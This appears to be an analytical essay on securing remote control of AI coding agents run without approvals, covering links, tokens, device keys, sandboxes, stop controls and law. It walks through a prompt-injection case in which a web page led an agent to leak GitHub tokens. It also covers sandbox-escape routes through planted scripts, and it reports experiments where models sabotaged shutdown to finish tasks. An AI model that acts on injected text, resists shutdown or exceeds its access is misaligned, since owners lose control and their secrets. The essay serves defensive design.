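The server makes the token by drawing a long random number. If the number has 128 bits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and an attacker who tried a billion a second would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average to find the right one. In practice, an attacker has to get a copy of the token rather than guess it.

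A well-designed server stores only a hash of the token, a value that is easy to compute from the token but practically impossible to reverse. When someone opens the link, the server hashes the token it receives and checks the result against the stored hash. Someone who steals the server's database can't use the hashes to get in.

MinusX's *Remote Agent Sessions* describes a link of this kind for a data-analysis tool. The user copies the link into an outside agent such as Claude Code, which can then run database queries and edit dashboards in one MinusX conversation. MinusX stores only a hash of the link's secret and calls the link a "bearer capability", to be treated like a password. The link stops working after four hours, or after 30 minutes of inactivity. It also stops working if the user presses Stop or creates a new link, or if an administrator turns the feature off.

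If a user creates a link at 11 p.m. and the agent finishes at 11:40 without closing the session, a 30-minute idle limit makes the link expire at 12:10 a.m. Someone who finds it in a log the next morning can't use it. An intruder who finds it at 11:30 p.m. can keep the session active and may never reach the idle limit, but a four-hour total limit still ends the session at 3 a.m.

The same limit would be awkward for the developer with the overnight coding job. A four-hour link made at bedtime would still work when she checked at two in the morning, but it would have expired by breakfast. If she has to be at the computer to make another, she has a reason to ask for a longer limit, which would also give a thief more time.

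MinusX places some limits on autonomy. The outside agent can move around the app freely, but the user who opened the session must review anything before the tool saves or publishes it. The link does not give the agent that right of review.

### Other kinds of credential

Codex's app server accepts two kinds of token from programs that connect over a network. The simpler one, the capability token, is a secret string in a file, much like the secret in a MinusX link. *From codex mcp-server to codex app-server* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex compares hashes in constant time. The comparison takes the same time whichever character is wrong, so an attacker can't time the refusals to work out the secret piece by piece.

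The other kind of token carries signed statements. One names the issuer, the system that made the token, and another names the audience, the server it is meant for. The issuer computes a signature from these statements and a secret it shares with the server. When the token arrives, the server repeats the calculation and rejects the token if the signature differs, which it would if even one letter had been changed. The server can also check the issuer, the audience and the token's period of validity. Vaughan allows a 30-second difference between clocks.

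Naming a token's audience is useful when a company runs several agents. If a token for the test machine leaks, the server on the production machine will refuse it. The thief can still use it on the test machine, because the signature proves who issued the token, not who is presenting it. Revoking a signed token can also be harder than revoking a random one. A server that checks only the signature keeps no list of valid tokens, so the owner must either wait for the token to expire or change the shared secret, which cuts off everyone else too. Anyone who steals the shared secret can make new tokens.

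A pairing code can be much shorter than a token because an attacker has so little time to guess it. For example, a code of eight characters, each a letter or a digit, has about 2.8 trillion possible combinations. An attacker making 100 guesses a second for five minutes would have about a one in 94 million chance of guessing it. If the code stayed valid for a year, the chance would rise to about one in 900. After pairing, the code is useless, and security depends on the credential that the phone received in exchange.

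The strongest design ties that credential to a private key that stays on the device. During enrolment the device creates a pair of keys and gives the server only the public one. At each login the server sends a new random message, the device signs it with the private key, and the server checks the signature with the public key. An eavesdropper who records the exchange can't reuse it, because the next message will be different.

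| Credential | Can a thief use a copy? | What ends its use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bearer link | Yes | A time limit, or the owner stops it | MinusX session link |
| Single-use pairing code | Only if he gets there before the owner, and with Codex he also needs her account | First use or expiry | Codex pairing |
| Signed token with issuer and audience | Yes, at the server it names | Expiry or a new shared secret | Codex app server |
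| Credential tied to a device key | Not without the private key | The owner removes the device | Anthropic's Trusted Devices |

### How links leak

Most leaks of a session link don't require an attack. The browser saves the address in its history and may sync that history to the user's other devices. Web servers and company proxies often log full addresses, and more people have access to those logs than to the agent's session. A screenshot sent to a colleague may include the address bar, and a shared screen may show the QR code. People also forward links, and a chat service may open one automatically to generate a preview.

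Agents can also expose the secret, because MinusX users paste the link into an agent's conversation and the secret becomes part of the transcript. If that agent is Claude Code with Remote Control connected, Anthropic stores the transcript on its servers and shows it on the owner's other devices. The link's four-hour limit matters because the transcript will usually be kept for longer than that.

The app server avoids some of these leaks by keeping the token out of the address. A connecting program sends it in a header, a separate part of the request that doesn't appear in browser history and that servers are less likely to log. OpenAI's own client reads the token from an environment variable and sends it only over an encrypted connection or to the same machine. OpenAI also advises against typing a token on the command line, where it can be saved in the command history. According to Panasenko's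 notes, Codex blanks out the relay token before it prints an error about a malformed response, since people paste error messages into public bug reports.

None of this helps if the owner never sets a token. In documentation from April 2026, OpenAI warned that, during the feature's rollout, app servers listening beyond the local machine accepted connections without a login by default. It called the feature "experimental and unsupported" and told users to configure authentication first. The default still weakens the case for relying on the connection, because an owner who forgets one option loses the whole defence. An interlock that allowed full access only when a token was set would catch the mistake without restricting owners who had set one.

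Local connections need some protection too. A web page open in the developer's browser can try to contact programs on her computer. Browsers generally label such requests with the site they came from, and the app server refuses requests that carry the label. This check doesn't stop a malicious program running outside the browser, which can leave the label off.

### What Trusted Devices adds

With the Trusted Devices setting in Claude Code, Remote Control relies less on an account login and more on a device key. Each browser, phone or desktop app enrols its own credential, and Anthropic keeps the public key along with the device's name, platform and enrolment time. The fingerprint or face scan that renews the 18-hour sign-in happens on the device, and Anthropic never receives it. People whose computers can't scan a fingerprint or face can use a hardware key or sign in again.

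Requiring an enrolled device blocks a thief who has copied the login cookie from the owner's browser, which might otherwise be enough to let him act as her. It does less against someone who can complete a full sign-in. Anthropic allows enrolment shortly after such a sign-in, so an attacker who has tricked the owner out of her password and second login step could probably enrol his own device. It would appear in her list of trusted devices, and she could remove it at once if she noticed it.

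A stolen phone is another risk, because an enrolled device requires no new identity check for 18 hours after the last one. If the developer last confirmed her identity at nine in the morning, anyone who takes her unlocked phone that evening can steer the agent until three the next morning. For a sensitive agent, she might prefer a face scan every time.

The setting is off by default, and an organisation must turn it on for all its members or none. Once it is on, members who have switched off usage reporting through certain settings lose Remote Control until they turn reporting back on. Sessions that are already running continue without the device requirement until they end, so turning the setting on does not remove an intruder from an existing session. If a member can't sign in after losing a device, an administrator can use a separate command to revoke all of that person's logins and enrolled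 devices.

Trusted Devices treats all permission modes alike, as this second position recommends. The same face scan opens a session where every command needs approval and one where nothing does. A compromise would be to require a fresh scan before each instruction to an agent in bypass mode. The scan would take the developer a second and would stop the thief with her unlocked phone from instructing the agent. Anthropic's servers can't currently enforce this rule because Claude Code doesn't report bypass mode to them. Claude Code on her laptop would have to request the scan itself or start reporting the mode.

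### Sessions with several people

The argument so far assumes that the agent has one owner. In a shared session, several people control the agent, and even a perfect login system would only distinguish them from one another.

Warp, a terminal program for developers, has a feature also called Remote Control. Warp's *Remote Control* describes how a user can click once to publish a running session of Claude Code, Codex or another agent and copy a link to it. Anyone with the link can watch, and the publisher can also let viewers send input, approve commands and redirect the agent. Only the publisher can revoke access, and the link works until they stop sharing or close the session.

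Suppose the developer publishes her overnight job and gives a colleague permission to edit. She has access to the customer database and he doesn't, but the agent runs with her credentials. If he asks it to "check the billing records for duplicates", the agent can read records that his own account could not open. He may mean no harm and may not know where the data came from. The database will log the access under her name. Letting the host's permissions carry over was reasonable when the person on the phone already held them, but here they pass to someone whose employer chose not to grant them.

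Requiring approval doesn't fix this if the colleague can give it himself. Even people with view-only access may see a password that works outside the session.

Each added participant gives an attacker another way to reach the agent. Suppose each participant has a 1% chance a year of losing control of an account or device that can instruct the agent. With six participants and independent risks, the chance that at least one loses control is 5.9% a year, and the illustrative loss in bypass mode rises from $475 to about $2,780 a year. In practice the risks are not independent, because colleagues use the same chat service and company login, and a leak from either could expose all six at once.

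The people who should have access also change. A contractor whose work ends on Friday may still have the link on Saturday. If the link has no time limit, the publisher has to remember who received it, and the only person who can revoke an editor's access will probably be asleep if he sends a bad instruction at two in the morning.

MinusX avoids some of these problems by allowing only one controller at a time. While an outside agent is connected, MinusX freezes the user's chat box and logs every action to the conversation. The limit prevents two people from giving conflicting orders, but a team that wants to work together would find it restrictive.

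A separate login for each person would suit teams better, with the session recording who gave each instruction. Everyone could watch and suggest changes, but any command that used the publisher's credentials would wait for her approval. She could still run the agent in bypass mode for her own instructions, but the software would have to give it less autonomy when following anyone else's.

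## The case for containing the agent instead

An interlock or a strong login lowers the chance that a stranger's instruction reaches an agent that will act on it. People who favour containment assume that such an instruction will eventually get through, so they try to limit what an attacker could steal or destroy through the agent. In their view, an owner can let the agent act without approval and still control it remotely, provided it runs in a disposable machine with no valuable credentials.

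In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison (2025) tells developers to assume that anyone who can get text in front of an agent fully controls what it does next. He calls a sandbox the only credible defence, since a second model that looks for attacks will miss some. Willison himself used a fresh Docker container when he needed to get a newly released AI model running on a separate Nvidia computer. A container gives programs their own view of files and the network, so a fresh one holds little beyond what the job needs. He logged in over SSH, started the container and left Claude Code to work in bypass mode while he had breakfast. The job took 40 minutes and three more prompts.

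### A request for both at once

In issue 31908 of Claude Code's public GitHub repository, a user asked to combine Remote Control with bypass mode inside a Docker sandbox. The user wanted to "monitor and control sandboxed agents from the web or mobile app", according to the copy of the request in SynapseAI's *combine remote-control with –dangerously-skip-permissions*. An interlock would block this combination on an ordinary laptop, but this user had already confined the agent.

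Docker (2026) made it possible to combine bypass mode with Remote Control on 19 August, in version 0.39.0 of Docker Sandboxes, though it did not mention the issue in its release notes. Each sandbox is a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, and Docker shares only the project folder with it. Docker's *Claude Code* explains that the sandbox starts Claude Code in bypass mode by default. The owner can then allow Remote Control by changing one setting on the host, the computer that runs the sandbox.

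Docker keeps the credentials for Remote Control on the host and supplies them through a proxy, a program that passes requests between the sandbox and the outside. If the owner turns the setting off, the proxy stops supplying them, even to sandboxes that are already running. Docker also discards any environment variables and tool configuration that arrive through the remote service, because someone on the remote side might otherwise be able to give the agent a password or tool that the owner had deliberately left out.

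### Files, network and credentials

A sandbox has to limit which files the agent can access, which servers it can contact and which credentials it can use. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why the first two limits depend on each other. If the network is open, a hijacked agent can send out any secret file it can read. If the network is restricted but the files aren't, the agent can escape the sandbox and regain network access, for instance by editing a script that later runs outside the sandbox.

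A leaked credential can defeat both limits, because it works from anywhere. Willison describes an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated on OpenHands, another coding agent. Text on a web page included a request for the agent to help with "debugging" by searching its environment variables for GitHub tokens, encoding the result and opening a web address that ended with it. The attacker could then read the token in his server's log. The attack would have failed if the environment had held no token, or if the sandbox had blocked access to the unfamiliar server.

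Willison thinks it is easy to restrict an agent's access to files but much harder to restrict its access to the network. One difficulty is that stolen data can still leave through an approved server. An agent that is allowed to post to GitHub for its work can also post a secret there, where the attacker can read it.

Sandboxes also differ in how much of the agent they enclose, as Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* shows. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but the agent's file-editing tools and its connections to outside tools still run on the host. Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has let owners make the editing tools refuse any path outside the working folders, in every permission mode. Even so, by default the agent can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode it can do so without a prompt unless the owner has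 turned on a strict setting.

Anthropic says that Claude Code's built-in sandbox is not enough for fully unattended runs. It recommends running the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime, which applies the same kind of restriction to every part of Claude Code. The runtime starts with no network access and almost nowhere to write, and the owner then adds what the job needs. This always includes a connection to the model's provider, so "no network access" in practice means access to a very short list of servers.

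An intruder on the control channel can read any file the agent prints in the conversation, even if the agent's network access is limited. Protection against a stolen link therefore depends mainly on what the agent can read and which credentials it can use.

### Keeping the real credential outside

Anthropic's cloud sessions let an agent push code to GitHub without putting the owner's GitHub token in the agent's virtual machine. Git, running inside the machine, has a substitute credential that works only with a proxy outside it. When the agent pushes a change, git sends the request and the substitute credential to the proxy. The proxy checks the credential and then the request, including whether the push is going to the branch set for that session. If both are acceptable, the proxy attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

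Docker uses a similar method for the keys that programs use to call online services. According to the developer-tools company Tessl, the agent sees a fake value in place of each key, and a proxy on the host swaps in the real one. Docker says the keys are never stored inside the sandbox.

The proxy has to check where a request is going before it replaces the fake value with the real key. Otherwise, an intruder could get the real key by telling the agent to send the fake value to his own server. In version 0.51.0, released on 3 November, Docker (2026) stopped making the swap for custom secrets that have no named destination.

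A proxy stops an intruder from stealing the key, but he can still use it while he controls the agent. If the proxy forwards every request to a cloud provider, it will attach the real key to a request to delete the backups just as it would to a request to list them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. Anthropic's branch check is stronger because it examines the action. Such checks are harder to write for a database, where a query that helps with the job may look much like one that copies the customer list.

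### One stolen link on three machines

Suppose the developer shares her overnight job through a session link that lets viewers instruct the agent as well as watch it. A thief finds the link while the agent is in bypass mode and asks the agent to find any credentials and copy whatever looks valuable.

| Where the agent runs | What the thief can do | What the developer must do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
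| Her laptop, with no sandbox | Read her files and saved keys, push code as her, install a program that stays | Revoke the link, replace every key, probably wipe the laptop |
| A container with a cloud key and ordinary network access | Do whatever the key allows in the cloud account | Revoke the link, replace the key, check the whole cloud account |
| A container with no secrets and no network access beyond the model provider and the relay | Read the project, spoil the night's work, plant bad code in it | Revoke the link, delete the container, discard or inspect the work |

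The second container protects the laptop, but the most valuable things may be in the cloud account. If the key has full administrative rights, the thief could do more damage with it than with the laptop's files. Cutting off the container's network would not be enough, because the agent could print the key in the conversation. The thief could then use it from his own computer, even after the developer revoked the link. If the key were behind a proxy, revoking the link would end his access to it.

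In the third container, an attacker can take only the project itself. That may be no loss if the project is open source, but it could be serious if the project is a company's unreleased product. A sandbox can't hide the code from an agent whose job is to edit it.

In the earlier formula, containment reduces L, the loss if a harmful action runs. If the third container cuts L from $50,000 to $500, the expected loss in bypass mode with remote access falls from $475 a year to $4.75. Any L below $2,500 would keep the expected loss under the $24 a year of an agent with no remote access.

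Containing the agent also reduces the damage from hostile web pages and packages, which neither a login nor a ban on remote access prevents. With that risk included, the third container costs about $14 a year and keeps both bypass mode and remote access. Giving up bypass mode costs $75 a year, and giving up remote access costs $974.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers designers a rule for deciding when an agent needs supervision. It considers three properties:

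- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says that until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session. An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. It needs human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

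Meta illustrates this with an email assistant. A spam message contains instructions to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. The attack works because the assistant reads spam (A), can see the inbox (B) and can send mail (C). The designer can remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or B by keeping it away from real data. To remove C, she can let the assistant write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft.

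Meta drew on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. His version concerns data leaks. Meta's condition C covers changing state as well as communicating externally, so it also applies to an agent that deletes a database without sending anything out.

The overnight job on the laptop has all three properties: it reads packages and documentation from the internet (A), can use the developer's saved keys (B), and can push code (C). Under the rule, it should not run without supervision. If the project is public, moving the job to the third container removes B. If the code is private, B remains, but the container's closed network and disposable machine largely remove C. Either way, the agent can run without a person approving each action, much like the research assistant in Meta's example, whose browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins.

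Meta wrote the rule for prompt injection and doesn't discuss a stranger on the control channel, but the rule can be extended to cover one. The stranger's messages are untrusted input, which adds A. The stranger also reads the agent's replies, which adds at least the communication part of C. A leaked link can therefore give all three properties to any agent that has B, including the one working on private code in the closed container.

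The gap matters most for agents that satisfy the rule by reading only trusted material. Another of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change some production systems with little human intervention. It has B and C, and its designers remove A by filtering what it reads by author. If someone stole a link to this agent, the filter might never examine their instructions, because they would appear to come from the user.

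Human approval might not help either if the thief receives the approval requests. Meta requires supervision but does not specify how to verify the supervisor. It also warns that the rule doesn't address excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes, and that some background processes will be hard to fit within the rule because asking a person to approve actions would be disruptive or ineffective.

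### When the work needs more access

A sealed container is often too restrictive for the job. Moving an old codebase to a newer language version usually requires downloading packages, and testing the result may require a database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. If a job fails overnight because the container blocked a server it needed, the owner may respond by allowing access to far too many servers.

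Sandbox products also offer exceptions to their isolation for convenience. Docker has an optional setting that lets a sandboxed Claude Code open and read tabs in the host's browser. Docker keeps the login token for this connection out of the sandbox, but the agent may still be able to read any site where the developer is signed in.

Supporters of containment reply that most jobs need much less access than a laptop provides. The developer could let the agent connect only to the servers that supply packages, test with made-up customer data, and push to a single branch through a proxy. She would also be interrupted less often when she does want to approve actions, since Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use.

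She can also do the risky parts of a job at different times. Meta describes an agent that starts with internet access but no sensitive data, then permanently loses outside communication before it reaches internal systems. For the migration, the agent could download every package first. The developer would then close the network and copy in the private code. Hostile text the agent had already read might still spoil the work, but it couldn't make the agent send the code anywhere. She would also have to disconnect the phone link, or an intruder could use it to read the code.

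Some agents can't be kept away from the systems they could damage. An agent that repairs a live production database needs access to that database, and the concern is the damage it could do there. Containment can protect everything else, but to protect the database itself, the owner still has to rely on approvals, a secure login or a ban on remote instructions.

### When the sandbox fails

When Anthropic introduced its sandbox, it wrote that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". It is more cautious in its current guide, where it writes that isolation reduces the impact of a breach but doesn't eliminate the risk, and that an agent with any network access can still leak what it can read.

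Docker's release notes describe three flaws in features that connect its sandboxes to the outside. On 24 July 2026 Docker introduced SSH access to sandboxes, and by default those connections carried keys such as the owner's GitHub token into the sandbox. Docker corrected this five days later. In August it fixed a flaw that let files land outside the intended destination when the owner copied them out of a sandbox, and in November it stopped links in shared folders from redirecting copies to other parts of the host. None of these flaws required the agent to break through the virtual machine itself, and an owner can reduce this kind of risk by using fewer of those features.

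Containment can be worthwhile even if it sometimes fails. If 1% of intruders escaped from the third container and caused the full $50,000 loss, the expected loss, including losses from hostile web pages, would rise from $14 to $28 a year. More than about 4% would have to escape for it to exceed the $75 a year expected with an agent that needs approval at the machine.

An intruder may not need a flaw in the sandbox to get out, because the agent's work eventually leaves it. In Docker's default arrangement, the agent edits the real project folder, and its changes appear on the developer's laptop at once. The intruder could ask the agent to add a line to a test script that sends him the developer's SSH keys. Nothing would happen overnight, but when she ran the tests on her laptop the next morning, outside the sandbox, the script would have access to everything the sandbox had protected.

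Anthropic warns of a similar problem with Claude Code's configuration files. If a sandboxed session can write to them, it can plant commands that run without a sandbox the next time the owner launches the program. The sandbox runtime automatically blocks writes to some of the most dangerous files, but on Linux it draws up the list of blocked files at launch, so it doesn't protect copies in a repository that the agent downloads later. Anthropic advises owners to review the writable folders after an unattended run.

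Docker's clone mode makes that review easier. The agent works on a private copy of the project, while the original is read-only. The developer then fetches the changes and can read them all before running anything. This replaces many approvals during the night with one in the morning, but it protects her only if she reads carefully enough to notice the extra line.

### Advice without enforcement

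A September 2026 version of Anthropic's guide to permission modes lists isolation as "Required" for fully unattended bypass runs. Claude Code does not enforce this for an ordinary user account. It does check for the root account, but the developer would not normally be using root on her laptop.

Remote Control doesn't sandbox its server sessions by default, and Anthropic tells owners who want sandboxing to turn it on in a settings file. sadcoder-press' *Integrating Claude Remote Control with OpenClaw* (2026) shows how easily someone can combine Remote Control with bypass mode. The blogger asked OpenClaw, another AI agent, to set up a permanent Remote Control service in bypass mode on a rented virtual server. The session appeared on the blogger's phone, and Claude could reach every resource on the server.

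A rented virtual server is a virtual machine, so this set-up arguably followed Anthropic's advice. It kept the agent away from the blogger's own computer, but it gave Claude the same capabilities as the blogger's existing agent. The value of that isolation depends on what those capabilities include.

Companies can only partly enforce isolation. The only kind Claude Code can enforce itself is its built-in sandbox, which Anthropic considers insufficient for fully unattended runs. An organisation can give all its developers a ready-made container, but Anthropic calls this "a convention rather than an enforcement boundary", because Claude Code will also run without it. To prevent that, administrators need separate software that controls which programs employees can install and run.

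Docker comes closer to enforcing isolation by supplying the sandbox and bypass mode together. When a user launches Claude Code through Docker Sandboxes, the isolation is in place before the agent starts. But the same user can still open another terminal and run Claude Code directly on the laptop.

Anthropic could make Claude Code allow bypass mode and Remote Control together only inside a sandbox it recognises. Claude Code already recognises some sandboxes, since it skips the root-account check inside them. The user who filed issue 31908 could then use both features, while the developer on her unprotected laptop would have to choose one or move the job into a sandbox.

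The check could confirm that the agent was in a sandbox, but a sandbox containing a production cloud key would also pass. A stricter check could search for credentials at launch and stop the agent from starting if it found any. That would also block agents with only harmless test keys, unless the owner could mark those keys as safe, and she might mark a production key by mistake.

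## The case for keeping remote access as a brake

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, but someone still has to stop the agent when it does damage. If the developer's overnight job starts deleting the wrong test data at one in the morning, the only person likely to stop it is the developer, who is in bed. Supporters of the fourth position argue that an agent in bypass mode with nobody at the keyboard already has the least oversight of any agent, and that cutting off its phone link would leave nobody able to intervene.

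The same objection applies to an interlock that disconnects the phone, because the agent might keep running afterwards. An interactive Claude Code session does this when an organisation withdraws Remote Control, although Anthropic makes a Remote Control server shut down in that case.

### What a phone can stop

When a phone connects to Claude Code, it shows the subagents already running, which are helpers the main agent starts for parts of a job. From her phone, the owner can stop one and let the others finish, or type the command that exits the session. GitHub's Copilot CLI lets a remote user follow the work live, answer the agent's questions, queue the next instruction and stop the session at any time.

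Not every agent has such controls. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others, including IBM's watsonx and the automation tool n8n, could run autonomously but had no documented stop. The reviewers didn't test the products, so some may have had an undocumented one. On some business platforms, administrators could only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so they might hesitate when only one agent is misbehaving.

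### Waking the owner

A stop button is useful only if someone knows when to press it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them, although a stop was available in 340 of those. Most of the incidents involved things like deepfakes and biased scoring, so they are a weak guide to coding agents, but they suggest that people often don't use a stop when they have one.

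Claude Code can notify the owner's phone, with one setting for permission prompts and questions and another for whatever the agent decides is worth reporting. Bypass mode has hardly any permission prompts, so the first setting rarely produces an alert, and the second depends on the agent detecting that something has gone wrong. Alerts are therefore least reliable in the mode where the owner most needs them. They work better in auto mode, where repeated blocks by the classifier lead to a permission prompt, which can trigger a notification. Even then, Anthropic warns that an iPhone's Focus modes can suppress or delay the alert, and many people turn one on when they go to bed.

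A separate monitor could raise the alarm instead. Perez cites an experiment in which a simple monitor flagged about 95% of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. A coding agent can take that many steps in under a minute. A sleeping person couldn't get to her phone that quickly, but software could pause the agent and then wake her.

In the earlier made-up figures for bypass mode, an ordinary phone link adds $451 a year to the expected loss from intruders. Hijacks by hostile text in web pages and packages cost another $950 a year, with or without the link. To pay for itself, the link would have to let the developer stop 47% of those hijacks before they did any harm, which is a high rate for someone who may be asleep when they happen. With the stronger login, the link adds only $24, so stopping one hijack in 40 would be enough. The link would be worth somewhat more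 if the developer could also use it to stop the agent's own mistakes.

### Handing out the rights separately

The developer needs only two of the five rights, watching and stopping, to use her phone as a brake. A designer could grant those two widely, restrict approving and instructing to a few verified devices, and let people raise the agent's autonomy only at the machine.

| Right | Who could hold it remotely | What an outsider could do with it |
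|---|---|---|
| Watch | Any device signed in to the owner's account | Read the code and any secret on display |
| Stop, or switch to a stricter mode | The same devices, and perhaps a colleague | Waste the night's work |
| Approve | A verified device, after a fresh identity check | Let through the action that is waiting |
| Instruct | A verified device, after a fresh identity check | In bypass mode, almost anything |
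| Switch to a looser mode | Nobody | Nothing, unless he reaches the keyboard |

Limiting remote access to watching and stopping the agent makes the brake much cheaper. Suppose an intruder with that access would cost the developer $5,000 in leaked secrets and $300 in lost work. If the chance of such an intruder is 1% a year, the link costs her $53 a year on average. Even with the ordinary login, stopping one hijack in 18 would cover that cost.

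Existing products only partly separate the different kinds of remote access. By default, GitHub copies Copilot CLI sessions to the user's account, where she can view but not steer them. To steer one, she has to switch on remote control for that session or in her settings. GitHub describes no setting that would let her stop the agent without also being able to instruct it. Anthropic's Trusted Devices setting applies the same check to viewing and steering, so an owner can't make stopping the agent easier than instructing it.

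Watching is the more dangerous of the two widely shared rights because an agent may print secrets. According to Anthropic, the classifier in auto mode blocks the agent by default from printing a live credential into the conversation, but bypass mode has no classifier. A designer could show most watchers only a summary with the current task, the number of files changed and the last error, and keep the full conversation for verified devices. The developer could probably have seen from the summary that her agent was stuck on billing.

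An outsider with the right to stop an agent could halt its job every night, and the owner might respond by disconnecting the brake. The outsider might not need access to the control channel. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) studies "external" kill switches, which are signals placed in the web pages or tool outputs that an agent reads. Anyone who controls those pages or outputs can use one to stop a malicious agent or sabotage a useful one.

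Perez describes a case in which someone changed his display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut down. The agent did so, and also deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The impostor got all three because he could ask the agent for anything in conversation. A separate stop control would have only let him shut the agent down.

### Stopping the program or asking the model

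An owner can stop an agent from a phone in two ways. She can press stop on a subagent, and Claude Code, which is an ordinary program, ends the task. She can also type "please stop deleting things", but that message goes to the model and works only if the model understands it and complies.

Perez reports an experiment with over 100,000 trials on 13 models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish a task. Some did so even when told to allow the shutdown. These were artificial tests, and Perez notes that models resisted shutdown at a far lower rate, about 16%, in a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations. Perez concludes that a stop has to depend on controls the agent can't alter, disable or get around.

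On an unprotected laptop, Claude Code's stop control doesn't necessarily stop everything the agent has set up. The agent's commands normally run under the same user account as Claude Code itself, so an agent in bypass mode could schedule a script that runs after its session has ended. It could do this without trying to resist shutdown, for example by scheduling a nightly backup as part of its ordinary work. If the agent ran in a container, shutting the container down from outside would end every program inside it, but not jobs the agent had already started on other machines.

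A typed instruction has more force in auto mode. If the developer writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as a boundary and blocks pushes until she lifts it. That gives her a partial brake, since the agent can keep working on everything else. The boundary can disappear if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message, so Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anything that must hold. Deny rules also apply in bypass mode, where a typed instruction works only if the model follows it.

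Stopping the agent at the wrong moment can also cause damage. If the developer halts it halfway through changing a database, some tables may have the new format and others the old one, and the application may stop working. A good remote control would therefore offer "stop after this step" as well as "stop now", and show which step is running.

### When nobody answers

Suppose the agent asks for permission at three in the morning and gets no reply. The software could treat the silence as consent, but then the request would only delay the action. It could wait, which is safe but may waste the rest of the night. Or it could deny the request and let the agent work on something else.

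Claude Code usually keeps a permission prompt open until someone answers. The main exception is a prompt to delete a critical location, which has a two-minute limit in both auto mode and bypass mode. Anyone at the keyboard can stop the timer by pressing a key. If time runs out, Claude Code denies the command and tells the agent what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further deletions of this kind immediately until someone sends a new message.

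Refusal suits these deletions because they are hard to undo and the rest of the job can usually continue without them. It would work poorly for a request for a database password that every later step needs, because the agent might spend hours looking for a way around the missing access. The protection also covers only two standard deletion commands, and other commands can destroy the same files. The owner can remove the time limit or, in bypass mode, turn off the prompt so that the deletion runs without approval.

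When Claude Code forwards other kinds of dialog to a phone, such as a choice of model after a safety refusal, it waits five minutes for an answer and then takes the option that does nothing.

### When the link drops

A lost connection is harder to handle because the owner may not know whether the agent is still working. Her phone may show "Remote Control disconnected" or "Can't reach", but Anthropic says she can't tell from either message.

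If the laptop loses its internet connection, the agent soon stalls, because it needs Anthropic's servers to generate each new step. A command that has already started, such as a script that deletes ten thousand files, can still finish. If only the phone loses its signal, the agent keeps working and the developer can't stop it. The same happens if the Remote Control connection fails while the laptop can still reach the model.

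During a long network outage, an interactive Claude Code session stays open and reconnects when the network returns, which protects work left running overnight. Server mode instead exits after about ten minutes, so an agent is less likely to run for long without its remote controls.

Some industrial machines have a dead-man's control, which halts the machine when the operator lets go. An agent could likewise pause whenever its owner failed to check in, but she would have to set an alarm every few hours to keep it running. It would be more practical for an agent that lost its connection to continue with work that is easy to undo and refuse deletions, pushes and deployments until the connection returned. A faulty router would then delay the riskiest steps without ending the job. Anthropic describes no such fallback for interactive sessions.

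### What governments require

The best-known legal demand for a stop button is in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to let the people overseeing a high-risk system interrupt it so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The stop doesn't have to be remote, so a button on the machine could satisfy the rule if the overseer works beside it. Perez points out that the Act doesn't specify who may order a halt or what evidence they need.

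Article 14 is unlikely to cover a personal coding agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate category, so the article applies only to those that count as high-risk. The uses listed in *Annex III* include recruitment, credit scoring, policing and safety components in the electricity supply, but not writing software on one's own laptop. A company that sold the same agent to help keep a power grid safe could have to comply, but not until 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect in July postponed the rules for these uses by 16 months.

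Other laws apply less directly to the developer's problem. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven, only three of which target a system in operation. One is the EU's Act. Another is a Korean law that lets government agencies require even users to activate an emergency shutdown. The third is a Vietnamese law that requires developers and providers to respond to serious incidents, if necessary by suspending the system. The Korean power applies only to imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, so it wouldn't help with a ruined billing module.

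In the United States, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability if a system could cause catastrophic harm. The bill had not become law when Perez reviewed it in October. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need emergency shutdown powers, and notes that AI confined to data centres is fairly simple to shut down.

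A stop of that kind would reach the developer's laptop, since her agent depends on a model in a data centre, but it would shut down far more than she needs. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, and Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. With a phone, the owner can stop one agent, or one part of its work, without stopping anyone else's.

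These texts therefore don't require a remote stop for a personal coding agent. The closest support is Perez's own proposal for a duty to keep an agent stoppable at each place where someone could halt it. That would favour a brake on the machine as well as at the model provider, but it wouldn't require the brake to use the same channel as the owner's orders.

### A brake that strangers can attack

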